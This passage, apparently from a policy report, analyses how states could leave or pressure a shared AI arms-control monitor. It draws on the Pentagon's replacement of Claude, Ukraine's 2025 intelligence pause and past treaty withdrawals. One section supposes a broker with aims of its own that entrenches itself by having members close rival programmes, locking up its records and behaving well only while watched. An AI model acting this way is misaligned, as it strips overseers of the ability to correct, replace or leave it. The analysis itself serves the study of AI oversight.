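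Some officials also thought the dispute would end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, expecting an agreement before the deadline. A state leaving an AI broker could face this problem more widely. If its agencies thought the government might soon rejoin, they would have less reason to invest in a replacement, and the rebuild would take longer.

The head of RunSafe Security, a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. An internal department memo, described in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*, let units apply to keep Claude past the deadline for critical national security work if they had "no viable alternative" and submitted a plan for reducing the risks. The memo gave priority to removing Anthropic's products from especially sensitive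 systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

The department found replacements quickly. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban, and the department also signed contracts with Google and xAI. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster. But one contractor had told Reuters in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither Michael nor the contractor offered test results, and both had reasons to favour one side, so it is unclear whether the military's analysis got better or worse.

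A different model may also make different mistakes. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for the errors they had learned to expect from Claude and miss those of its replacement. A state that switched from a shared monitor to its own AI could have the same problem, so its monitoring might stay poor for some time after the new system was running.

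### When Claude left Maven

Officials and the BBC's sources disagree about how long the removal took. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He expected the rest to move by the end of the month.

On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter said the military had still been using Claude the week before, for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. The BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also cites several sources who described Claude as embedded in Maven. It gives no separate date for Claude's removal from Maven.

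The accounts may conflict less than they appear to if parts of the military moved at different times. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, quote a Marine Corps colonel who said as early as 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. The late users may also have had access to Claude outside Maven. But Michael said all the Maven work had moved, and he had an obvious interest in presenting the removal as smooth. The BBC's account is also hard to check because several of its sources, who included former officials and contractors, were anonymous.

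The department gave MeriTalk the same statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered more narrowly that it was not doing so for war or supply-chain activities, which leaves open some other uses.

If the statement of 5 October is right, the exit took just over seven months and finished more than five weeks after the deadline. That is much faster than the contractor's estimate for recertification, and it suggests that a determined government can replace even a deeply embedded AI system during a war. But Anthropic's model remained available throughout, rival companies had comparable products, and the military kept all the images and other data that Claude had analysed. In the formula's terms, the department had a short rebuild time and six months' notice, so it never had to go without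 an AI model.

It is less clear what the department gained on the original dispute. OpenAI says its contracts with the department bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though the wording and enforcement may differ from what Anthropic wanted. Michael did point to one benefit that would have been worth having without any dispute. He said the department no longer relied on a single model, and he called the earlier reliance a mistake.

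### A week without American intelligence

Ukraine had no notice and far less choice. On 28 February 2025, Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky argued on camera at the White House. The United States paused military aid to Ukraine on 3 March, and on 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. Two days later, the satellite company Maxar said the US government had suspended Ukraine's access to a programme that supplied commercial images.

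At talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to immediately lift the pause, which had lasted about a week.

American intelligence had helped Ukraine find targets for its long-range weapons and had warned it of Russian missiles and bombers. Reports at the time differed on whether Washington withheld all of this or kept passing on some defensive warnings. Ukraine also lost access to images of Russian bases and troop movements far behind the front, which its own drones could not easily reach.

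The greatest effects may have been in Kursk, the Russian region where Ukrainian troops had held territory since August 2024. Russian forces advanced rapidly there during the pause and by 13 March had retaken Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held. An unnamed Ukrainian officer told Time that the pause had led to hundreds of deaths. But Russian drones had been attacking the only good supply road for weeks before the pause, and Ukraine might have lost the town anyway.

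Even with hindsight, it is very hard to tell how much a week of poor visibility harmed Ukraine. A government trying to estimate v before leaving a broker would know much less. The Ukrainian figure would also be a poor guide to peacetime, because a country under attack can lose lives within hours of missing a warning, while a treaty violation might take months to become dangerous.

The pause was probably also too short to reveal the full loss. Ukrainian planners could still use last week's pictures of a bridge or an airfield, but not last month's pictures of an air defence battery that had since moved. If the pause had continued, more of what they knew would have gone out of date.

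Ukraine could replace some of the intelligence immediately. France said it was still sharing its own, and Ukraine already had access to radar images from the Finnish company ICEYE and could still watch the front line with drones. None of these could fully replace the American satellites that detect the heat of missile launches around the world, and Europe had no comparable system in service.

### How far Ukraine's dependence has fallen

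In January 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that Ukraine had depended overwhelmingly on American intelligence a year earlier, but that France now provided two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. If he was right, Ukraine had found another supplier for most of its intelligence very quickly.

The claim is disputed, and it is unclear what the two-thirds refers to. France could supply two-thirds of the images or reports that Ukraine receives while the United States still supplied nearly all the warnings of missile launches. A simple count would then greatly exaggerate how well Ukraine could manage without American help. France also had an interest in showing that Europe could defend itself, while Ukraine had reason to avoid offending either supplier.

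Washington's behaviour offers some indirect evidence. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the United States had threatened to withhold intelligence and weapons to press Ukraine into accepting a peace plan. Eight months after the first pause, American officials evidently still thought that losing this support would hurt Ukraine. However, the threat came before Macron's claim and also covered weapons, so it doesn't show how much Ukraine's dependence on American intelligence had fallen by 2026.

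Moving from American to French intelligence would still leave Ukraine dependent on an ally, though a second supplier would make another sudden pause less damaging. Ukraine also never chose to give up its existing supply, so its experience is evidence of the harm from losing intelligence but offers little evidence about when a government would accept that harm in order to leave.

### When the rivals keep the broker

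The Pentagon lost a model that analysed its evidence but kept the evidence, while Ukraine lost evidence that it could not collect for itself. A state that left a shared AI monitor after relying on it might lose both the analysis and the observations behind it, along with the rival's permission to make new ones.

Finding a replacement would also be harder, because a new shared monitor would need the consent of the governments it would monitor, and they might see no reason to replace one that still worked for them. The Pentagon could hire OpenAI without asking its adversaries, and Ukraine could accept French images without asking Russia. A state could also choose a new AI to analyse its own evidence without its rivals' consent.

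A member also could not easily force the broker to continue its service during the changeover. According to a Washington Post report cited by The Decoder, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the Trump administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until it had a replacement. The administration could consider this because Anthropic was an American company. Most members' laws would not reach a broker hosted by an international agency or a rival.

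The greatest difference is that the broker also serves the state's rivals. Neither Anthropic nor the CIA was supplying the other side, so Russia did not receive the intelligence that Ukraine lost. After a state left a broker with many members, the others could still receive satellite findings about it. They might also keep years of records about its bases, exercises and repairs, which would help them interpret new findings.

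The departing state could ask the broker to delete those records, but it could not easily confirm that nobody had kept a copy. If the host had trained the AI on them, deleting the files would not remove everything the system had learned. The state could move its launchers and change its routines, but that would be expensive and look even more suspicious. It would be better off if it had its own copy of the records on its rivals, since both sides would then start with similar knowledge.

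In an agreement between only two states, one state's departure might end the service for both. The harm to the departing state would then depend on how much of its own verification capacity each had kept. Suppose a full rebuild takes five years, the departing state has 20 percent of its capacity left and its rival has 80 percent. The rival would recover in one year and the departing state in four, so for three years only the rival would have full capacity.

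The formula leaves out this disadvantage unless v includes it. If seeing poorly while its rival saw well cost the state $2.5 billion a year instead of $1.5 billion, those three years would add $3 billion, raising the exit cost from $7.8 billion to $10.8 billion. Leaving could therefore cost a government more because its rival had kept more inspectors, even if its own capacity had not changed.

The rivals would lose information too, because a departing state could remove the broker's sensors from its territory and stop sending declarations. After a few years, the old records would be much less useful. The departing state's disadvantage would be greatest just after it left, when the records were still recent and it had barely started to rebuild its own verification.

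## How a threat to leave restrains a broker

If the people who run a broker would rather change its conduct than lose a member, a state that is able to leave is safer even while it stays, and it may never have to leave. This protection weakens as leaving becomes harder for the state, but how much it weakens depends on what the operators, or the AI itself, would lose if the state left.

### Leaving and complaining

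In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with a firm or other organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Customers mostly use exit and citizens mostly use voice, but the two options affect each other. Managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who could go elsewhere, and loyalty leads some people to stay and complain for a while when they might otherwise have left.

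The option to leave can also reduce the pressure to improve, because those most likely to complain may leave first. Hirschman observed that Nigeria's railways stayed inefficient even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers most bothered by the poor service had switched to lorries and no longer complained to the railway. Its managers had little reason to respond to the lost business, because the government covered the losses. In a shared monitor, the states with the best verification of their own would probably notice its errors first and could leave most easily. If they left, the remaining members would be those least able to detect its errors.

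*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) explains that states have many forms of voice, or ways to seek change from within an organization. They debate, vote, make private deals and ask for exemptions. When these methods fail, a government may threaten to leave, and the other members then have to weigh losing it against changing the rules.

### When a threat is credible

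Let h be the harm that a state expects from staying on the disputed terms, and E its exit cost. Compared with membership on fair terms, staying costs the state h and leaving costs it E. Leaving is therefore better only if

h > E.

If h is smaller than E, the state would hurt itself by leaving, and the operators have little reason to believe that it will.

Only harm that the state would avoid by leaving counts towards h. A biased settlement that the state has already carried out does not count, unless the broker is likely to repeat the bias. If a bias costs the state $600 million a year and the state expects it to last ten years, h is $6 billion before discounting future losses.

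In the earlier invented example, the exit cost was $1 billion for a state with all its verification capacity, $4.4 billion with 60 percent of it and $7.8 billion with 20 percent. The state would therefore leave over a harm of $6 billion if it had kept 60 percent of its capacity, but with 20 percent it would put up with that harm, or any other up to $7.8 billion.

A government could bluff about leaving, since nobody else knows exactly how much it would lose by leaving. But the monitor's operators can read its budget, and a state that has publicly closed its inspectorate would have trouble convincing them that it could manage without the monitor.

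Even a credible threat can fail. Let L be what the operators lose if the state leaves, c what it would cost them to give way, and p the chance they see of the state carrying out its threat. They have a reason to give way only if

pL > c.

If the state's departure would cost them $400 million and the change it wants would cost $100 million, they should agree to the change once they think there is at least a 25 percent chance that the state will leave otherwise. If the change would cost $500 million, they should refuse even if they are certain the state will leave.

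### Outside options and the terms of a deal

An AI broker would also propose terms between its members, and a state's outside option, meaning what it could secure without a deal, could affect those terms before anyone threatened to leave. In the simplest version of the bargaining solution that John Nash published in 1950, each side gets the value of its outside option plus half of the total gain from the deal.

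Two rivals might use an impartial broker to divide benefits worth $10 billion. If each could secure $4 billion alone, the deal adds $2 billion. The broker splits that gain equally, so each state ends up with $5 billion. If one state then neglects its verification until it could secure only $1 billion alone, the deal adds $5 billion. An equal split of that gain leaves the weaker state with $3.5 billion, $1.5 billion less than before, and its rival with $6.5 billion.

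This result depends on what happens while the two sides disagree. Nash's rule fits a dispute in which talks have stalled and each side has only what it can secure alone. If the monitor keeps working during the dispute, and a state loses it only by leaving, a weak outside option may not matter. On this view, an outside option changes the terms only if it is better than the share the state would have received anyway. A state with a $5 billion share could not credibly threaten to leave for $1 billion, or even for $4 billion. Weaker members would therefore benefit from a rule requiring the monitor to keep supplying findings to everyone during a dispute.

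### The same analysts find the harm and make leaving possible

The condition h > E assumes that a state knows it is being harmed. A state with good satellites and analysts can check the broker's findings against its own, so national verification capacity helps it detect errors and also makes it easier to leave. If that capacity atrophies, the state is less likely to notice harm and less able to respond when it does.

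Suppose a state with full capacity has an 80 percent chance of noticing that the broker is biased against it, and that this chance is proportional to the state's capacity. The last three columns of the table give the chance that the state both notices the bias and would be better off leaving, for different amounts of total harm.

| Capacity left | Exit cost | Chance of noticing | Harm of $3bn | Harm of $6bn | Harm of $10bn |
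|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.0bn | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | $4.4bn | 48% | 0% | 48% | 48% |
| 20% | $7.8bn | 16% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

With 20 percent of its capacity left, the state would be right to leave over a harm of $10 billion, but it would probably never discover the harm. An ally could help a great deal by sharing its findings. With 60 percent left, the state has about an even chance of discovering a harm of $3 billion, but it would lose more than that by leaving. Better information would not make its threat to leave credible in that case, though it might help the state complain. A government that can show photographs of launchers the monitor missed may persuade other members even if everyone knows it cannot leave.

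In practice, large harms are usually easier to notice than small ones. Anyone who wanted to exploit a member would choose harms that are hard to see, so the table may be too optimistic about deliberate bias.

A state's threat to leave would be strongest in the first years after joining, when it knew least about how the broker behaved. In the earlier model of decay, a state that paid for half the necessary upkeep had 72 percent of its capacity left after five years, which would raise its exit cost from $1 billion to about $3.4 billion. Its bargaining position would be even stronger before it joined. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues that powerful states write safeguards such as veto rights into founding treaties because they need weaker states to take part.

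### Why an able broker is hard to control

States would also find it harder to leave if the broker became very good at its work. *The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, describes a trade-off for anyone who governs through others. A competent agent is hard to control because its contributions give it leverage. Tight control weakens that leverage, but it also stops the agent from developing and using its abilities, so the policy may fail.

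The usual theory of delegation treats controlling an agent mainly as a problem of information, because agents know things their principals do not. The article *Competence versus control* treats power as the more fundamental problem. A government may know exactly what an intermediary is doing and still be unable to manage without its expertise, credibility or capacity to act.

The members of an AI broker could design it only to count objects at declared sites under published rules. Its work would then be easy to check, but it would miss hidden sites. Or they could give it every image, shipping record and intercepted message they were willing to share and let it look for patterns that no human would find. It would probably catch more violations, but they would lose more by dropping it.

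Leaving this second kind of broker would hurt even a state that had kept every analyst, because the state would lose findings it could never have produced itself. The earlier formula would count these findings as part of F, the value of the lost cooperation. This loss is less worrying than the atrophy of a state's own capacity, which leaves the state worse off than if it had never joined. A state that only gives up a very useful service may return roughly to where it was before it joined. But both losses weaken a state's threat to leave.

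Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an extreme version of the dilemma, in which an AI far more capable than any human institution has authority over a limited field such as verifying a treaty. Rost compares this AI with a central bank. Legislators may know less about interest rates than central bankers, but their economists can see whether inflation is on target. Legislators can also question the bank's officials and replace its leaders. These checks work separately, so a bank that reveals little about its reasoning may still have to answer to the legislature.

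Rost argues that all these checks would weaken together if the overseers could no longer judge the work for themselves. They might keep a formal right to override the AI but not know when to use it, and a right to leave a broker would have the same weakness.

He acknowledges the objection that any system too complex for people to follow might fail his standards, which come from democratic theory. He replies that the standards give mixed results for existing institutions and do not rule them all out. His argument is probably weaker for a monitor than for an AI with wider powers, because people can check many of a monitor's findings by visiting a site and counting what is there. The argument applies better to settlements, since a government may be unable to tell whether a complicated package of concessions was the best it could have got.

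### Whether dependence gives a broker power

Even if a state could lose a lot by leaving, others can't necessarily use that to make it do what they want. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, used bargaining theory to examine a similar claim about trade, that a state gains political influence over partners that depend on it more than it depends on them. He showed that unequal dependence is not enough, because trading economic benefits for political concessions must also leave both sides better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone would.

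Suppose a host already charges a member the highest fee the member would pay to stay. The host also wants the member's vote at the United Nations, which the member values at $300 million. To get the vote without driving the member out, the host would have to lower the fee by $300 million. If the vote is worth $500 million to the host, both can gain from a deal. If it is worth only $100 million, the host would rather have the money. The member is equally dependent in both cases. If the host had been charging less than the maximum, it could demand the vote without lowering the fee, but it would gain more by raising the fee unless it valued the vote more than the member did.

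If Wagner is right, a dependent state is less likely to face endless political demands, but the host could still take much of the benefit through fees. The argument also applies only to open bargaining. An operator who secretly skewed findings towards a friendly government would not need the victim's consent, and a careless operator could harm members without wanting anything from them.

### What happens when states threaten to leave

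States often use exit from international organisations as a bargaining tool. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and 534 organisations. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, by the same researchers, reports that the states wanted to negotiate a change in two-thirds of these cases. About half of the states that left later came back.

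Governments threaten to leave much more often than they actually leave. The 2026 brief reports that by some calculations about 90 percent of threats are never carried out, while Khan (2025), in *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*, quotes Vabulas as putting the share at 80 percent. Vabulas explains that countries back down because they change their minds, their government changes, or talks make some progress. Only the last of these suggests that the threat worked, so neither figure shows how often threats succeed.

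The clearest success in the brief is the United States' 2018 threat to leave the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The United States negotiated lower costs for itself, particularly in comparison with China, and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. It had asked for a specific change, the other members had good reason to keep it in the union, and the waiting period gave them a deadline.

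Donald Trump's threat to leave NATO in the same year is harder to assess. The allies moved faster towards spending 2 percent of GDP on defence, but they had already agreed to that target in 2014, and Russia's intervention in Ukraine had given them their own reason to meet it. The first Trump administration also announced that it would leave the World Health Organization, but that threat ended because an election brought in a new administration, which cancelled the withdrawal on taking office regardless of any reforms the organisation was considering.

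Change may also come long after a state has left. The United States left UNESCO in the 1980s and returned in 2003, citing the agency's budget cuts and new hiring policies as reasons to rejoin. But it also wanted international support for the Iraq war, so reform was only part of the reason it returned. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that exit alone rarely brings deep reform.

They also find that states are more likely to leave when their preferences differ greatly from those of other members, or when their power is declining. A declining state has more bargaining power now than it expects to have later, so it has a reason to act early. A state that was losing its verification capacity would have a similar reason. But governments cannot threaten to leave often, because others stop believing threats that are never carried out. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that political risk firms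 are more likely to downgrade states that do leave, and that other countries are less likely to sign treaties with them.

These findings probably overstate how useful an exit threat would be to a state that depended heavily on an AI broker. The data leave out governments that never threatened to leave because leaving would obviously have hurt them too much. The best-known successes also involve the United States, which few organisations would want to lose.

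A state could also misuse a threat to leave a monitor. Vabulas observes that states that do withdraw from institutions are often trying to escape accountability. Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017, after the court's investigations into human rights abuses there. A state that a shared monitor had correctly accused of cheating might threaten to leave unless the operators retracted the finding.

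### When the operators want members and money

The people who run an AI broker might respond to a member's threat to leave. If they needed members and fees, they would have a reason to correct errors, replace managers or retrain the system to keep a valuable member. The evidence from international organisations applies best to this case.

Carnegie and Clark (2020) studied reforms at the World Bank between 1944 and 2018 and found that international organisations tend to reward the allies of their most powerful members in normal times. When an organisation performs poorly, it also makes concessions to other states to prevent unrest or departures. An AI broker's operators might behave the same way. A small state's threat to leave would then count most after the monitor had made an embarrassing mistake and least during a long run of good results, when the state's finance ministry would also be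 most tempted to cut the verification budget.

The threat's effect also depends on how much income the operators would lose. If 40 members each pay $50 million a year, one departure would cut the operators' income by 2.5 percent. Operators backed by a rich government could ignore that loss, much as Nigeria's railway managers could ignore lost freight.

Some operators would refuse to give way even to their largest customer. Anthropic, for example, kept its limits on military use even though it lost the Pentagon's business as a result. An operator that firm would protect members from a powerful state that wanted an accurate finding changed, but it would also be much harder to correct when its policy was mistaken. An operator anxious to keep every member might issue vague findings that offended none of them, which would protect its income but make the monitor less useful.

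### When the system is well aligned

Here, a well-aligned broker means one that would reliably try to report accurately and settle disputes fairly by standards its members had agreed on. It would still make honest mistakes, but it would correct them when a member showed it evidence. Members would therefore need enough capacity to find the mistakes, but they would not need a credible threat to leave to get them corrected.

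Even this broker might offer worse terms to a state that could not manage alone. If its task was to find terms that both sides would accept, it might consider how each would fare without a deal, as in Nash's bargaining solution. Members could avoid this by instructing the broker to divide benefits equally, by need, or by some other rule. But the stronger state would have to agree to that rule, and might do so only if it did not yet know that it would be the stronger one.

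Members would also have to know that the system was well aligned. A system that behaved well only while people were checking it could have the same record as a well-aligned one for years. Being able to leave is therefore insurance against misjudging the system's aims, and its value depends on how confident members can be about those aims and how much damage a mistake could do.

### When the system has aims of its own

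A threat to leave is least reliable if the AI has aims that the member states did not intend. If those aims do not depend on anyone using it as a broker, the AI may be indifferent to states leaving. The threat would then not directly affect its behaviour, although its operators might still respond by retraining or replacing it.

An AI whose aims depended on continued use would have a reason to stop members from leaving. It could serve them well, and for a time the threat of exit would seem to be working. But it could also make leaving harder. It might recommend that members close programmes that duplicated its work, keep its records in a form that other systems could not use, or propose settlements that it would have to adjust constantly. Once leaving would hurt members more than the harm the AI intended, it would no longer need to behave well to keep them. Its good conduct while members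 could easily leave would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave after leaving became too harmful.

Rost considers three reasons why an AI able to overcome its constraints might still accept correction. It might value accepting correction, which would mean that the alignment problem had been solved. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to achieve that for such a capable system. Or it might reason that keeping people's trust made it more effective. This last reason is the closest to a response to exit threats, because members can withdraw their trust, but it would hold only while the AI needed that trust.

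With a system like this, a state's ability to leave would matter more than its ability to threaten to leave. Even if the threat had changed nothing, a state that noticed the problem early might limit its losses by leaving, provided it could bear the consequences and the AI could not stop it.

### Leaving together

If several states left together, the operators would lose more, and each state could pay less to leave. Suppose five allies have each kept 20 percent of their capacity, and each faces an exit cost of $7.8 billion if it leaves alone. If they leave together, they can share the $0.8 billion cost of rebuilding, so each pays $0.16 billion. Suppose they also keep half of the $1 billion in cooperation that each would lose by leaving alone, and rebuild in two years instead of four by pooling their specialists. Poor verification then costs each of them $3 billion, and the exit cost for each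 falls to about $3.7 billion.

A harm of $5 billion to each ally would therefore justify leaving together but not leaving alone. If the savings depend on all five leaving, each ally should leave only if it thinks there is at least a 68 percent chance that all the others will. If the other four decide independently, it must be about 91 percent sure that each one will leave. Without a firm agreement, all five might stay even though they would all be better off leaving together. The operators could also break up the group by offering one ally a private concession.

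Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one country's withdrawal from an organisation does not normally lead others to follow. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger did leave the Economic Community of West African States together, after it had suspended them following military coups, and formed their own alliance. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that withdrawals do not usually destroy an organisation, although the departure of founding members makes this more likely. In an agreement between only two rivals, either could end the broker's role by leaving. This would give each a strong threat against the operators, but carrying it out would remove whatever restraint the agreement had placed on its rival.

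States can also complain together without threatening to leave. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to proposed EU rules on the right to collective action, such as strikes, and the European Commission withdrew the proposal. As Rost recounts, the Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked support among member governments in the Council, so the parliaments' objections may not have been decisive.

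### Leaving in part

A state can put pressure on a broker without leaving. It can withhold its fees, refuse to supply some data or ignore certain findings. A state usually loses less by taking these steps than by leaving, so it can credibly threaten them over smaller harms. Vabulas told Khan that the United States owed the United Nations $1.5 billion, and described withheld dues as a way for powerful states to influence what organisations do. Kenya has stayed in the International Criminal Court while remaining hostile to it.

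Withholding data would harm a monitor more directly than withholding money, because the monitor could find out less. It would also affect every other member. If a state stopped sending information about its missile bases, its rivals might suspect it of hiding missiles and stop sending theirs. Iran made a partial exit of this kind in 2022, when it removed monitoring cameras but remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A falsely accused state would be particularly unwise to withhold the data that could clear it.

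A state could keep its access to the monitor and ignore only the findings that were wrong. But if the agreement made findings binding, the other members might treat this as a violation. The state would also need its own satellites and analysts to know which findings to reject. With them, it could accept the monitor's count of a rival's bombers, for example, but dispute its count of launchers. Without them, it could reject findings it disliked, but it couldn't tell whether they were wrong.

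## When a costly exit helps, and what other controls remain

A state that would lose a lot by withdrawing has less leverage over a broker, but its promises to rivals can also be more believable. If either side could leave an arms agreement without losing anything, neither could infer much from the other's signature, and both would keep preparing for the agreement to end.

### Why rivals might want leaving to hurt

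Suppose that each of two rivals has a 10 percent chance, in any year, of seeing an opportunity to rearm that it values at more than $1 billion, and a 2 percent chance of seeing one that it values at more than $8 billion. Each leaves the agreement if the opportunity is worth more than the exit cost. The chance that both are still members after ten years is about 12 percent if leaving costs $1 billion, and about 67 percent if it costs $8 billion. These invented figures show why a government might accept a high exit cost in return for its rival doing the same. If the rival could leave cheaply, the government would be unwise to scrap missiles that it might need again in three years.

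The atrophy of states' own verification could discourage withdrawal, and in one respect it would work better than a penalty. Sanctions depend on other governments, which may not want a quarrel with a great power, whereas a state that has let its own verification atrophy would automatically be left with poor monitoring if it withdrew. If two rivals had both closed their inspectorates, each would know that the other could not leave without several years of poor monitoring. On this view, atrophy helps the agreement last and saves money.

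The argument has some force, but weakening states' own verification is a bad way to keep them in an agreement. Great powers would probably keep most of their satellites, so the prospect of losing the shared monitor would do little to restrain the states with the largest arsenals. A government would also struggle to confirm that its rival had given up its own verification capacity, and the rival could rebuild it in secret before leaving. Cheating is more tempting when other states are less able to detect it, so losing this capacity might keep rivals in the agreement but encourage them to violate it.

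The loss of cooperation, F in the earlier formula, is a better source of commitment because even a state that had kept all its analysts would suffer it. The loss may extend to future agreements. Using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt argues that withdrawal damages a state's relations with the treaty's other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it.

### What withdrawal clauses do

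Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares withdrawal clauses to insurance. A government that can leave if things go badly is more willing to join and may accept stricter terms. But members that can leave too easily may quit whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others will invest less in an agreement they expect to fail. If leaving is too hard, states may refuse to join, or may stay and break the rules secretly. Secret violations would be especially dangerous under a shared monitor, because members that had stopped checking for themselves would depend on it to detect them.

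Many withdrawal clauses compromise by requiring notice, most often of six or twelve months. The departing state's obligations continue until the notice period ends, so it cannot lawfully test a banned missile the day after announcing its withdrawal. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the same reasoning for environmental treaties, where long notice should attract members by protecting them from each other's sudden departure.

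Withdrawal terms vary by subject. Helfer reports that Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found withdrawal clauses in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties, but in fewer than half of the security agreements. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, Koremenos (2016) finds that the typical treaty in her sample lasts for a fixed period, although theorists often assume that states make their commitments credible by limiting their own freedom to act. She argues that negotiators fit each provision, including those on monitoring, to the problem they face. If she is right, the members of an AI broker could reasonably have one rule for leaving the agreement and another for changing the monitor.

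### Three American withdrawals

Arms control treaties often require a departing state to explain itself, but generally let that state decide whether its reasons are good enough. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, let either side withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 because it wanted defences against missiles from states such as North Korea. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and later abandoned START II, which covered missiles with several warheads and had never entered into force. But it signed a new agreement with Washington limiting deployed warheads. Each side had used its own satellites to check compliance with the 1972 treaty, so the United States could still see as much of Russia after it left.

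The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 over a Russian missile that it said broke the ban. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so American officials had relied on their own intelligence to find the violation and lost no access by leaving. The withdrawal did end Russia's legal commitment to the ban, though the violation had already made that commitment less valuable. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

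The Open Skies Treaty is closer to a shared monitor, because its whole purpose was observation. Members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces, and no member could put a base off limits. Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* reports that they made more than 1,500 flights after the treaty took effect in 2002. In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave, accusing Russia of restricting flights near the Georgian border and over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The administration ignored the conditions that American law set for withdrawing, and the United States left in November, after six months' notice.

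The United States lost little information by leaving the Open Skies Treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports that when the United States signed the treaty, most analysts thought the flights would add little to what satellites already showed. But most other members had no observation satellites. George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State, called the flights "their only means" of easing security concerns with timely overhead images.

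When it left Open Skies, even the United States gave up shareable evidence that its satellites could not replace. *Turbulence in arms control*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, points out that governments can openly share what Open Skies flights show but usually keep satellite findings secret to protect their capabilities. In 2018 the United States had used a flight to support Ukraine after Russia captured a Ukrainian ship. A great power that left an AI broker might likewise keep excellent intelligence but lose findings that other governments would believe.

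The allies had much more to lose. The Government of Sweden's *Statement of the Foreign Ministries of France, Belgium, Czech Republic, Finland, Germany* (2020) records that twelve European countries regretted the American decision, shared Washington's concerns about Russia and intended to keep implementing the treaty. This meant coping with a shortage of certified aircraft and the loss of American money and expertise. They also had to address the risk that NATO members would pass images to Washington, which Davis lists among the obstacles to preserving the treaty.

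In January 2021 Russia began its own withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The Biden administration decided that May not to rejoin, and by early June the US Air Force had retired both of its Open Skies aircraft. The US allies stayed in the treaty, but Russia's exit would end their flights over Russian territory, the part that mattered most to them. Smaller members of an AI broker could suffer in the same way if a great power left easily and its rival followed.

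### Leaving the agreement and replacing the monitor

States could try to make leaving the agreement expensive while keeping the monitor cheap to replace. Let A be the cost of leaving the agreement, and M the cost of replacing the monitor while staying in it. A state leaves if it would gain more than A by rearming, and wants a new monitor if the current one does it more harm than M. Suppose rearming is worth $5 billion to the state and a biased monitor costs it $3 billion.

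| Arrangement | A | M | The agreement | The biased monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one way out, and it is cheap | $1bn | $1bn | Ends | Goes |
| Only one way out, and it is costly | $8bn | $8bn | Lasts | Stays |
| Separate ways out | $8bn | $1bn | Lasts | Goes, if the others consent |

Britain did something similar when it replaced Euratom's inspectors but remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. New START's limits also outlasted its inspections. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to the limits despite suspending its participation in the treaty. In both cases outsiders could still see a good deal during the change, through IAEA inspections in Britain and American satellites over Russia.

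Replacing a shared AI monitor might cost a state as much as leaving the agreement. Suppose that M, the cost of replacing the monitor, is $1 billion if every member has a copy of the records. If only the old monitor has them, and its successor needs three years to become reliable, the state also loses $1.5 billion a year from being less able to check on other members, which raises M to $5.5 billion. If there is also a one in three chance that the agreement collapses during those years, and a collapse would cost the state another $7.5 billion, M rises to $8 billion. That equals the cost of leaving the agreement, even though replacing the monitor and leaving are formally separate.

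Copies of the records would solve a large part of this problem, but the members would still have to trust the new monitor. They could run it alongside the old one for a year and compare the findings. But if the old system counted 40 launchers and the new one counted 46, members that could not check for themselves would not know which was wrong. A state that benefited from the lower count could insist on keeping the old system. To replace it, members therefore need a third source of evidence, such as a member's satellites, human inspectors or a competing monitor.

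### How draft AI treaties handle withdrawal

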